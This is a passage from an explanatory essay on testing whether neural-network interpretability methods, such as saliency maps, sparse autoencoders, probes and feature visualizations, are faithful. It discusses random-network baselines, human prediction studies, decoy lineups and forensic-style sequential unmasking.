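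Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its pictures closely resembled some of the heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants. The edge detector sometimes even marked the parts of an object that a person would expect to matter.

A very simple network shows how edges can get into a heatmap without any learning. The network slides one 3-by-3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest to give a score $s$. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

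$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter gave a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In an even stretch of sky, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same too. Near an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens with random filters as well as learned ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they didn't prove it.

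A method that passes these tests produces pictures that change when what the network has learned changes, but that doesn't make anyone's interpretation of the pictures right. A program that colored pixels at random would pass both tests, because its map would be different every time. Even if a heatmap marks a cat's ears only when the network has been trained, the network could be using their outline, their fur or the contrast with the wall behind them.

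### Disagreements about how to run the tests

Researchers have since disagreed about how to run these tests, including how to measure whether a map has changed, and about what a failure means. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the answer, the integrated gradients maps stopped resembling the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they ignored the sign, much of the resemblance remained. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which ran the test on a newer kind of image classifier, also got different degrees of similarity from two common measures of correlation. It seems sensible to test a map in the form that evaluators will see. If the published heatmap uses one color and hides the sign, the method should have to pass with the sign hidden.

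The order of randomization matters too. Randomizing from the output down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Those layers respond to edges and textures, so a faithful map may well still show traces of these features. A map that resembles the original halfway through is therefore weaker evidence against a method than one that resembles it when every weight is random.

A Guided Backprop map can't support a claim about what a network learned, because the map would look the same if the network had learned nothing. Someone could still argue that the map faithfully shows how the network responds to an image, since even a fully random network has filters that respond to edges. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a map might reflect something about the network's design.

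The shuffled-label test has a similar weakness when the images are too simple. A network that has memorized wrong labels for digits on a black background can still use only the digit, so a faithful map may mark the digit both for that network and for one trained on the correct labels. Photographs that contain several objects make a better test, because the two networks can rely on different parts of the same picture.

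### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Newer methods can have the same problem. Researchers often name the units of a sparse autoencoder from the images or passages of text that activate them most. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained autoencoders on the activity of the normal models and of several versions with random weights, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each.

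They then sampled 100 units from each autoencoder and scored them automatically. A large language model read the passages that activated a unit and described what they had in common. It then received passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the unit. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect judgment.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. To check that the scoring method could give low scores, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model new random numbers in place of each word every time it appeared. Scores fell to about the level of guessing. But the results depended on model size. In the 70-million-weight model, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one, and earlier researchers had found that the scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer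 models.

One unit in a random model responded to the word fragment "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The unit had only matched a string of letters, but the automatic description made it sound as if it responded to an abstract concept, nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

A random network can produce such units because it transforms a given word in much the same way every time. The word goes in as a fixed list of numbers and comes out as a scrambled list that an autoencoder can still detect. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether random networks only preserve the structure in their inputs or also add to it.

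They did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they mostly responded to one or a few. Some units in the trained models responded to varied words and still fit their descriptions well, whereas in the random models the descriptions tended to fit worse as the words became more varied.

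This helps explain why many interpretability researchers weren't very alarmed by the result. Units that respond to one word are the easiest to describe, so an average score can be high even if an autoencoder finds little else. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarized replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, and concluded that the results were valid but that the scoring method partly explained them. Heap and colleagues cite research on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They object to treating a high average score as proof, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

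Researchers can also retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and check whether the same units reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders on a random GPT-2 also got high scores, but their units didn't reappear. A unit that reappears is less likely to be an accident of one training run, although a consistent flaw in the method could also make it reappear.

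Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and partly randomized the autoencoder instead. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. This is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it seems, because the version that matched normal training was not very random and could still learn a lot. Training could turn each unit's direction up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, and at that angle the part added by training is three quarters as long as the part along the starting direction.

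Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dismiss. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and checked how many the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Testing on known features can therefore reveal what a method misses, in addition to the false findings that null networks can reveal.

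### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the task, because it tested a very large number of places without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT that has random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some patterns were correlated at the usual 5% significance level, although the network had never learned any language. A colored grid of those results looks much like a map of where BERT processes sentiment.

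This case is easy to fix with a multiple-comparison correction, like the one for the jelly beans. Without the correction, about 12 cells in a grid of 240 would pass by chance.

The harder case involves probes, simple classifiers trained to read some fact from a network's activity. The researchers trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT.

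The probes succeed on random networks because some of the difference between a review containing "terrible" and one containing "wonderful" survives a pass through random weights. Correcting for luck doesn't help here, because the probe can predict sentiment from the network's activity and will do so again on new reviews. But this success doesn't show that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

Trained networks sometimes do better than random ones in these comparisons. In one test, probes recovered words' parts of speech better from the middle layers of BERT than from the random versions. In another, researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from how a small Pythia model processed their names. The model's initial word vectors already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the final trained layers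 did clearly better than the random ones. Training therefore helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

To turn this comparison into a statistical test, a researcher runs the whole method on $B$ null networks and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. If that number is $m$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, for example, $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty null networks are enough for a significant result at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. A researcher who tests 12 layers has to correct for multiple tests, and would need at least 239 null networks for any layer to reach the corrected threshold of 0.05/12.

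### Choosing a null network

A fully random network is often too easy to beat. A trained network could beat it just because its weights have a more useful scale, or because it has learned something unrelated to the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives, most of them cheap because they don't require new training. They are useful against different rival explanations:

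| Null network | What stays the same | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The design and the inputs | Any network of this design would give the result |
| Random weights after the learned word vectors | The word vectors | The information was already in the word vectors |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
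| A layer's activity randomly rotated | The information, but not which neuron carries it | Any direction in the layer would do as well as the chosen neuron |
| A partly trained copy | What the network learned early | The result appears before the network can do the task |
| A network trained on shuffled labels | The images and the memorizing | The result needs no real link between images and labels |

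A random rotation is a demanding comparison for the claim that a neuron detects dog heads. Each direction it produces is a blend of many neurons. If the top images for these blends fit dog heads, or some other neat category, just as well, the neuron is not special. An evaluator's impression could then come from how easily people find a theme in any five pictures. Researchers can test this by showing people images from the null network mixed with images from the real one, without saying which are which.

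Null networks address only some of the four kinds of failure the paper describes. Estimation error covers results that vary with the random seed, the data or the settings, and false alarms from running too many tests. Larger samples and statistical corrections help with these. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher must give one label to a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Null networks often expose a third kind of failure, a mismatch between measurement and claim. This is the main problem with the sentiment probes, where researchers measure whether they can read sentiment from the network and then claim that the network learned to compute it.

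The deepest problem, according to the paper, is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a network has two parts, $A$ and $B$, that each switch on when a cat is present, and it answers "cat" if either is on. The network still works with $B$ disabled, which suggests that $A$ is the mechanism, but disabling $A$ instead gives equally good evidence for $B$. Both explanations would easily pass a comparison with a random network, and choosing the simpler one doesn't help because they are equally simple.

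The researcher can settle this by showing the network a photograph without a cat and forcing $A$ on. The network answers "cat", which shows that $B$ isn't the whole mechanism. Forcing $B$ on shows the same about $A$. In a real network, though, researchers usually don't know which parts can substitute for one another. The same problem affects the test of covering a cat's ears. If the network can use either ears or whiskers, the score may not drop, even though the network does use ears.

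### Feature visualizations and ordinary photographs

A feature visualization can depend on the trained weights and still mislead, because the search that produces it may end at an image unlike anything the network normally sees. Geirhos and colleagues found evidence of this when they fed visualizations back into an ordinary network. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, visualizations of a class produced activations about as different from those for photographs of that class as unrelated photographs did.

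The experiment used units in the last layer of Inception-V1 because each of them corresponds to a known class, such as a breed of dog. It compared ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes with photographs that the network had classified correctly. Three measures of similarity gave the same result.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since an image can show the defining features of a cat without the fine texture of a photograph. But the difference continued into the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects, and there a good image of a cat should have a lot in common with photographs of real cats. The higher similarity near the end is less reassuring than it looks, because the procedure optimized each image to activate a unit in the last layer.

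Geirhos and colleagues compare their test to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy. Top-activating photographs pass the test simply because they are photographs, and they can still suggest the wrong label. Someone who can alter the network can also falsify both kinds of picture.

Even a perfect feature visualization would leave a lot unknown, because it shows only where a unit's activation is highest. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for a blank white image and reaches its maximum of 1 for a dark gray square. As the square darkens from white, the activation might stay at 0 until medium gray and then climb to 1, or it might reach 1 by medium gray and stay there. The feature visualization is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to tell whether the response to medium gray is 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.5 will be off by 0.5 either way, and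 any other prediction will be further off in one of the two cases.

Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation on image $x$, with highest value $f_{\max}$ and lowest value $f_{\min}$. Someone who ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint will never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Whatever rule we use to turn the highest and lowest images into predictions, every unit has a counterpart with the same two images and the same two values for which the rule is wrong by at least this amount on some input. The images therefore can't guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint, or even a correct answer about whether a new image will activate the unit closer to its highest or its lowest value.

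This is true even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network or that its activation only rises as the pixels get brighter. The guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input, or when activation can't change much between similar images. Showing the top five or ten images doesn't provide the guarantee either, because units can match on all of those and differ on other images.

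The theorem concerns the worst case, and feature visualizations may be more informative about real units. People shown them can predict better than chance which of two photographs will activate a unit more strongly. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee of success. But the evaluator can't tell from a visualization whether it is informative about a particular unit. To find out, the evaluator has to measure the unit's response to other images, such as other shades of gray or, to test the claim about dog heads, images of cat heads and furry objects.

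## Asking evaluators for predictions and mixing in decoys

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation image is to ask people how good it is. Jacovi and Goldberg object that the answers measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because nobody understands the network well enough to see whether the explanation is right. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct answers to check the ratings against.

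Jacovi and Goldberg also reject automatic scores that compare an explanation with human answers. Those answers reflect what people think the network should have done, but an explanation method also has to work when the network is wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog" because of a leash on the floor, a faithful heatmap marks the leash, not the cat.

### Ratings of faithfulness

Researchers still ask for such ratings. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) built a classifier that describes a photograph with a few concepts, such as "orange legs and feet", and adds up how much each concept contributes to each possible answer. They showed 39 volunteers photographs with the classifier's answers and the concepts that contributed most. The volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the explanation and the prediction were causally related.

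Whether a concept affected the classification depends on the classifier's own arithmetic, which can differ from common sense. For one photograph of a Tibetan terrier, the top three concepts included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". A volunteer who knows that the breed isn't striped might well deny any causal link, even though the concept did raise the classifier's score. Volunteers were better able to judge another statement in the study, that the concepts were visible features.

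The method got better ratings than its rivals partly because a language model filtered the concepts first. Its instructions were to score concepts highly only if they avoided shortcuts, such as describing the background. But if the original network relies on backgrounds, this filter makes the explanations more convincing by leaving out something the network uses.

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* reports an average of 4.94 out of 7 for perceived faithfulness. One of the rated statements was that the explanation generally highlighted evidence relevant to the question. Anyone who can read the document can judge that without knowing which words the system used.

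People also give tidier heatmaps higher ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants compared heatmaps from networks trained in three ways. Maps from the normally trained network scored 2.02 for trust, and participants often called them too noisy. Maps from a network trained to resist small deceptive changes to its input scored 3.08, and adding a smoothing step raised this to 3.14. We can't tell from these ratings whether the noisy maps were the accurate ones.

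### Why hiding the method's name isn't enough

Researchers who compare their own method with older ones often hide which is which from raters. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 100 randomly chosen units from a type of sparse autoencoder trained on the image network DINOv3. For each unit, the raters, four people and two AI models, saw a set of four images from each of three methods, without method names. For each set, they described what the images had in common and scored how clear the shared concept was, from 1 to 4.

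The human raters gave the new method an average rating of 2.92, compared with 1.92 and 1.95 for the older methods. Both AI raters also ranked it first, and the raters agreed most closely when describing its images.

Hiding the method names stops raters from favoring a method because it is new or because a colleague invented it, but they can still favor recognizable pictures. The new method steers an image generator, trained to make natural-looking images, toward pictures that activate the unit, so it might produce four clear pictures with a common theme even for a unit that has no clear meaning. The names may not have been well hidden either, because one of the older methods often leaves fine-grained patterns that an expert would recognize.

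The researchers checked that all three methods activated the units about equally, so the clear pictures did activate the units they were meant to explain. But four pictures of wings could activate a unit because of a texture they share. The raters' agreement doesn't rule this out, since they all saw the same pictures. Zhou and colleagues call their score interpretability, not faithfulness, and acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural-looking evidence that matters to the network. The same raters could have tested faithfulness by predicting which new photographs would activate each unit.

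### Questions with a checkable answer

Researchers can check an evaluator's prediction by running the network, which they can't do with a rating. But the question has to test whether the evaluator understands how the network reaches its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary program that explains a network's answers by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they get better at spotting mistakes, even though the highlighting shows nothing about how the network reached its answer.

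In forward simulation, which Baer and colleagues used, the network's behavior determines whether people's answers are right.

Some questions have checkable answers but don't test faithfulness. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heatmaps that a method had made for a named object. They weren't shown the name and had to choose which class the network was focusing on. The researchers knew the name, so they could check the answers. But as with the Pointing Game, a program could score well by finding the object without using the network.

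*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a better question, though for text rather than images. Three people read a description of a sparse-autoencoder unit, then had to say which of two passages with similar meanings strongly activated the unit and which didn't activate it at all. A description that sounds good but is wrong would do badly on this test. The researchers hid the names of the methods that had written the descriptions and shuffled the order. With the best method's descriptions, people were right on 43.67 of 50 units on average, compared with 25 for guessing.

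### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues applied the same idea to pictures in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. For each unit, a channel in the image classifier Inception-V1, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it and nine that activated it least. Two new photographs appeared between the two sets, and participants predicted which one would activate the unit strongly. They then learned the right answer after each choice.

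In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs from a dataset. With no images to learn from, they were right close to 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. They were more confident with the photographs than with the feature visualizations, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. This surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

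Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks respond to natural images. Their reply seems reasonable for a claim such as "this unit detects dog heads", which is about photographs of dogs.

The second experiment, with 23 people, varied how many images they saw. With only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for feature visualizations and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 72% and 91%. Many papers show a single feature visualization for each unit, and an evaluator who sees just that image may predict only modestly better than chance. People familiar with image networks did no better than laypeople, although an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

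Participants also rated how intuitive the feature visualizations seemed. Their ratings varied widely and were neutral on average, even though the visualizations had helped them make predictions. Ratings alone would not have shown that benefit.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Matching photographs may be too easy. If nine images show dogs and the two new photographs show a dog and a truck, a participant could choose correctly every time without knowing whether the unit responds to heads, fur or grass.

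Zimmermann and colleagues therefore made both options from one photograph that strongly activated the unit. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. There were five groups of 50 online participants, and each participant answered 18 main questions without feedback.

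| Images that participants learned from | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 68% |
| Ordinary photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Of the two other groups, one saw a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, and the other saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Both also scored 66% to 67%.

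People who saw no explanation images were still right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simple rules of thumb may explain why. Always picking the copy that leaves the main object more visible would have been right about 63% of the time, as would always picking the copy whose square hides the plainer area. The 68% accuracy with feature visualizations is therefore less impressive than it looks next to 50%. The visualizations closed only a fifth of the gap between 60% and a perfect score.

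Carelessness is unlikely to explain the participants' scores. The researchers excluded participants who failed any of several checks, and two researchers who took the test themselves scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

Supporters of feature visualization hoped that an optimized image would isolate the part of a dog that matters to a unit, but in this test optimized images did no better than ordinary photographs. Results also varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. Participants did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but they were close to chance on most units and clearly below it on one. An evaluator should therefore ask for the results on the unit in the claim as well as the average for the method.

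### Later studies and what predictions miss

Later studies have asked for more detailed predictions about newer networks. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants saw five photographs that strongly activated a sparse-autoencoder unit, with the activation strength marked on each patch. They then predicted low, medium or high activation for 16 patches in each of ten photographs. Half of the ten photographs were random, which avoids a weakness of the earlier two-photograph test, where both options came from the extremes.

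This took the 21 participants about 25 minutes on average for two units. The researchers had chosen both from among the most strongly activating units, and the two units responded to tree branches and water, which are easy to name. The study therefore did not test how well people predict typical units. At that pace, one person would need about 2,000 hours to get through 10,000 units, so human evaluators can realistically test only a random sample.

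Correct predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. That inference assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg state as an assumption but don't endorse. The assumption fails if, for example, every dog in the test photographs stands on grass, because a dog head detector and a grass detector then behave alike. People can also predict correctly while misdescribing the rule, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants did.

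### Evidence lineups

When evaluators have to accept or reject a picture without making a prediction, researchers can mix in decoys, which are explanations known to be wrong or irrelevant, and count how many the evaluators accept.

Forensic scientists have tested a similar procedure called an evidence lineup. The examiner sees the suspect's print among fillers, which are prints from people known to be innocent, and doesn't know which is the suspect's. If the examiner picks a filler, the laboratory knows it's a mistake. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* describes two experiments in which evidence lineups consistently reduced the effect of suggestive information about the case.

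Kukucka and colleagues (2020) tested 43 experienced fingerprint examiners in *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*. The examiners compared marks from crimes with either one suspect's print or a lineup of prints, and the matching print was sometimes absent. Errors were rare, but the lineups occasionally exposed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. However, examiners using lineups also identified fewer matching prints and more often called the comparison inconclusive.

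A larger study of novices shows how such a drawback can arise. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, gave 347 undergraduates a short training video and eight fingerprint comparisons each. Half saw only a suspect's print, and the rest saw it among three fillers chosen to look similar.

| Decision | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
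|---|---|---|
| Suspect's print matches: picked the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Suspect's print matches: picked a filler | – | 40.8% |
| Suspect's print doesn't match: picked the suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Suspect's print doesn't match: picked a filler | – | 60.1% |

The fillers protected innocent suspects mainly by drawing wrong picks away from them. When nothing matched, students shown fillers still picked a print 73% of the time, twice as often as students who saw only one print. With fillers, 74% of picks of the suspect were correct, compared with 65% without them, but "no match" answers became less trustworthy. The students also became more overconfident when they declared a match, even though they learned immediately whenever they had picked a filler. A second experiment with forensic science students found the same problem.

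The students may have picked fillers so often partly because they had no "inconclusive" option. Kukucka and colleagues' examiners had that option and used it more when they saw a lineup.

The choice of fillers matters as well. *Lineup fairness*, which concerns eyewitnesses choosing among faces, cites earlier research in which accuracy was best when fillers resembled the suspect neither too little nor too much. In the computer simulations in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, adding fillers made no difference when the innocent suspect resembled the culprit much more than the fillers did. Decoy images that look like static would similarly be useless, even in large numbers.

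### Decoys for explanation images

*ConEx* (2026) used a task much like a lineup. Its 58 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose which of five candidate explanations matched it. They could choose up to three or decline to answer. These options let people express doubt but complicate the scoring, because someone who always chooses three at random will include the right one 60% of the time.

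For a claim about a unit, it seems better to show one explanation at a time. An evaluator who must choose among several can pick the least bad, but an interpretability claim may deserve outright rejection. Each item would consist of a set of images and a written claim, and the evaluator would answer "accept", "reject" or "can't tell". The items would come from three sources:

| Source of the images | Claim shown with them | What it means if evaluators accept it |
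|---|---|---|
| The target unit | The researcher's claim about that unit | The images seem to support the claim |
| Another unit in the same layer | The researcher's claim about the target unit | The claim may be influencing what evaluators see |
| A null network | A claim written from these images in the usual way | Evaluators find convincing themes in images that don't depend on learning |

If the claim is that a unit detects dog heads, images from a unit that responds to cat heads or fur would be a better decoy than images of trucks, which nobody would accept as evidence for the claim. The researcher should measure how the other units respond before using them, because a second unit that also detects dog heads wouldn't work as a decoy.

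When decoys come from a null network, evaluators should judge whether the images are good evidence that training produced a detector for the claimed feature. Asking only whether the description fits the unit isn't enough, because even random networks respond to edges, so "curved edges" could correctly describe a decoy unit.

All the images must also be made with the same program, settings, size and color scale. If decoys look grainier than real explanations, evaluators can reject them for that reason, much as the users in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example learned to distrust commas. To check for this, the researcher can show the images without any claims to a separate group and ask them to guess which are decoys. If this group does much better than chance, the decoys look noticeably different from the real explanations.

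Someone other than the evaluators should put the items in random order and keep the answer key. The evaluators can know that there are decoys, but not how many. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) recommends equal numbers of matching and non-matching items, as many items as practical, and a comparison group. It also advises recording inconclusive answers separately, because counting "can't tell" as a rejection would make hesitant evaluators look accurate on decoys.

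### Scoring the answers

Suppose evaluators judge 100 real explanations and 100 decoys, with no "can't tell" answers. They accept 62 of the real explanations and 41 of the decoys.

A paper that reported only the 62% would give the impression that most of the explanations had passed inspection. But the evaluators also accepted 41% of explanations that were wrong or irrelevant, so much of the 62% may reflect a general readiness to accept. The difference of 21 percentage points is more informative. An approximate 95% interval for it is

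$$0.21 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{100}} = 0.21 \pm 0.135$$

or 7 to 35 points. The evaluators can probably tell real explanations from decoys to some extent, but the study leaves open whether they do it fairly well or barely at all. To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, the researcher would need about 730 items of each kind.

The calculation assumes that the judgments are independent. If five people each judge the same 20 real explanations and 20 decoys, one unusually persuasive decoy could account for five of the 41 mistakes. The true uncertainty would then probably be larger than the calculated value.

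The difference in points also depends on how lenient the evaluators are. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, separates leniency from the ability to tell two kinds of item apart. It assumes that each item seems more or less convincing to the evaluator, and that the evaluator accepts it if it seems convincing enough. If the scores for real explanations and decoys follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is called the discriminability, or $d'$:

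$$d' = z(0.62) - z(0.41) \approx 0.305 - (-0.228) \approx 0.53$$

Here $z$ turns a proportion into the matching position on a bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0. A $d'$ of 0 means that evaluators can't tell real explanations from decoys. With a $d'$ of 0.53, an evaluator shown one of each side by side would find the real one more convincing about 65% of the time.

Suppose a more lenient group accepts 90 of the real explanations and 77 of the decoys. Its acceptance rate of 90% looks much better than 62%, but its $d'$ is 0.54, which is nearly identical. The second group says yes more often, but it is no better at telling real explanations from decoys.

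We can apply the same calculation to Rath and colleagues' results by counting a pick of the suspect as "accept" and anything else as "reject". $d'$ is then about 0.83 both with and without fillers. The fillers made students less likely to pick the suspect but no better at telling a guilty suspect from an innocent one, which agrees with the researchers' own analysis. Someone who saw only the drop in false matches from 35.7% to 13.2% would have concluded that the students had become much more accurate. Robson and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change a study's conclusion in this way.

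Even a high $d'$ wouldn't show that the real explanations are faithful. "Real" means only that the images came from the target unit, and some of the claims about them may be false. Decoys give the researcher explanations known to be bad but none known to be good, so they provide only half of the ground truth that Jacovi and Goldberg say is missing.

We can still estimate how many of the real explanations are better than decoys. Suppose evaluators accept worthless explanations 41% of the time, whether or not they are decoys, and accept every good one. If a share $g$ of the real explanations is good, then

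$$g + 0.41(1 - g) = 0.62$$

which gives a $g$ of about 0.36. If evaluators sometimes reject good explanations, the share must be higher. The sample is small, so even this minimum is uncertain, and the calculation doesn't identify which of the 62 accepted explanations are the good ones. To find out, the researcher would have to test the claims one at a time, for example by having people use each one to predict how its unit responds to new photographs.

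## Controlling the order in which evaluators see information

Evaluators who test a claim by predicting how a unit will respond usually know the claim already. They often also know who made it and what result that person hopes for. A laboratory has to reveal the claim eventually so that someone can judge it, but it can wait until evaluators have written down how they interpret the evidence.

### Sequential unmasking in DNA analysis

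The procedure in *Sequential Unmasking* came out of a December 2007 meeting in Washington and was meant for DNA analysis. A sample from a crime scene may be tiny, degraded or a mixture from several people, so analysts have to decide which signals are real. Suppose the sample shows clear peaks for variants 12 and 14 at one tested location, and a faint bump at 15. An analyst may read the bump as a real peak if they know the suspect has variant 15, but dismiss it as noise if they know the suspect lacks it.

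Krane and colleagues wanted analysts to finish interpreting the DNA sample before they saw anyone's profile. The analyst records which variants are present, how many people contributed and how likely the test is to have missed something, then lists the variants that would include or exclude a person. Next, the analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, and updates the list to describe the unknown contributor. The analyst also calculates how common matching people are in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last and checks it against the list.

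The calculation comes first because an analyst could otherwise loosen the criteria to fit the suspect. If the recorded criteria fit one person in 1,000, a match is fairly strong evidence. But if the analyst sees the suspect's profile, decides the test must have missed a variant, and adopts criteria that fit one person in 50, a match is much weaker evidence.

A case manager, who knows the whole case, decides what to test and how. For example, the material under a stain may call for a particular DNA extraction method, and the case manager can choose it without telling the analyst that the suspect has confessed. Krane and colleagues argue that the procedure is clearly feasible, because laboratories already interpret samples before they have a suspect in cases where they later find one by searching a database.

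### Limits on later changes

Under the 2008 procedure, analysts could change their interpretation as often as they liked after seeing the suspect's profile, as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, pointed out that documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. With Krane and others, they proposed a stricter version called Linear Sequential Unmasking, in which analysts reason from the evidence to the suspect, not the reverse.

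They didn't want to ban changes, since the suspect's sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight. They suggested several possible limits:

- The laboratory caps the number of changes, perhaps as a share of the original judgments.
- Examiners may add to their first analysis but may not delete anything.
- Examiners state their confidence in each judgment beforehand. They can revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but changing a confident one requires a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory forbids it.

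If an examiner's confidence ratings are low for much of a sample, several examiners can interpret it independently and agree on a reading before anyone sees the suspect's sample.

The letter proposes these limits without testing them, and each has a weakness. A cap may still allow the one change that matters. A rule that permits only additions would have let the FBI examiner add the five points he apparently began to see after looking at Mayfield's print. Examiners who want to be able to revise their analysis later can mark everything as tentative.

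### Deciding what comes next

In 2021, Dror and Kukucka expanded the procedure to cover forensic work that doesn't compare two samples, such as autopsies. According to the abstract quoted by CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics, experts should form a first impression from the raw data alone, without even the relevant context. They should then use three criteria to choose what to look at next, and document how each item affected their conclusion. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) defines the criteria as biasing power (how strongly an item might push an analyst toward a conclusion), objectivity (how much different analysts would agree on its meaning), and relevance (how essential it is to the task).

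Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned this into a worksheet. The case manager or examiner enters an item and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and writes down how to limit any harm. High ratings are bad, so the worksheet in effect scores subjectivity and irrelevance. The paper suggests ratings for common items, based on earlier experiments:

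| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample, for direct comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same evidence | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The suspect's sample and another examiner's decision have the same biasing power, but the examiner needs the sample to make a comparison. The laboratory should therefore delay showing the sample and withhold the decision. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories could set a cut-off for biasing power above which examiners never see an item, but they don't say where it should be.

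The database rankings need a more complicated plan. A colleague runs the search and shuffles the candidates. The examiner compares them without knowing the computer's order, then sees the rankings and scores and has to justify any change of mind.

### A proposed order for explanation images

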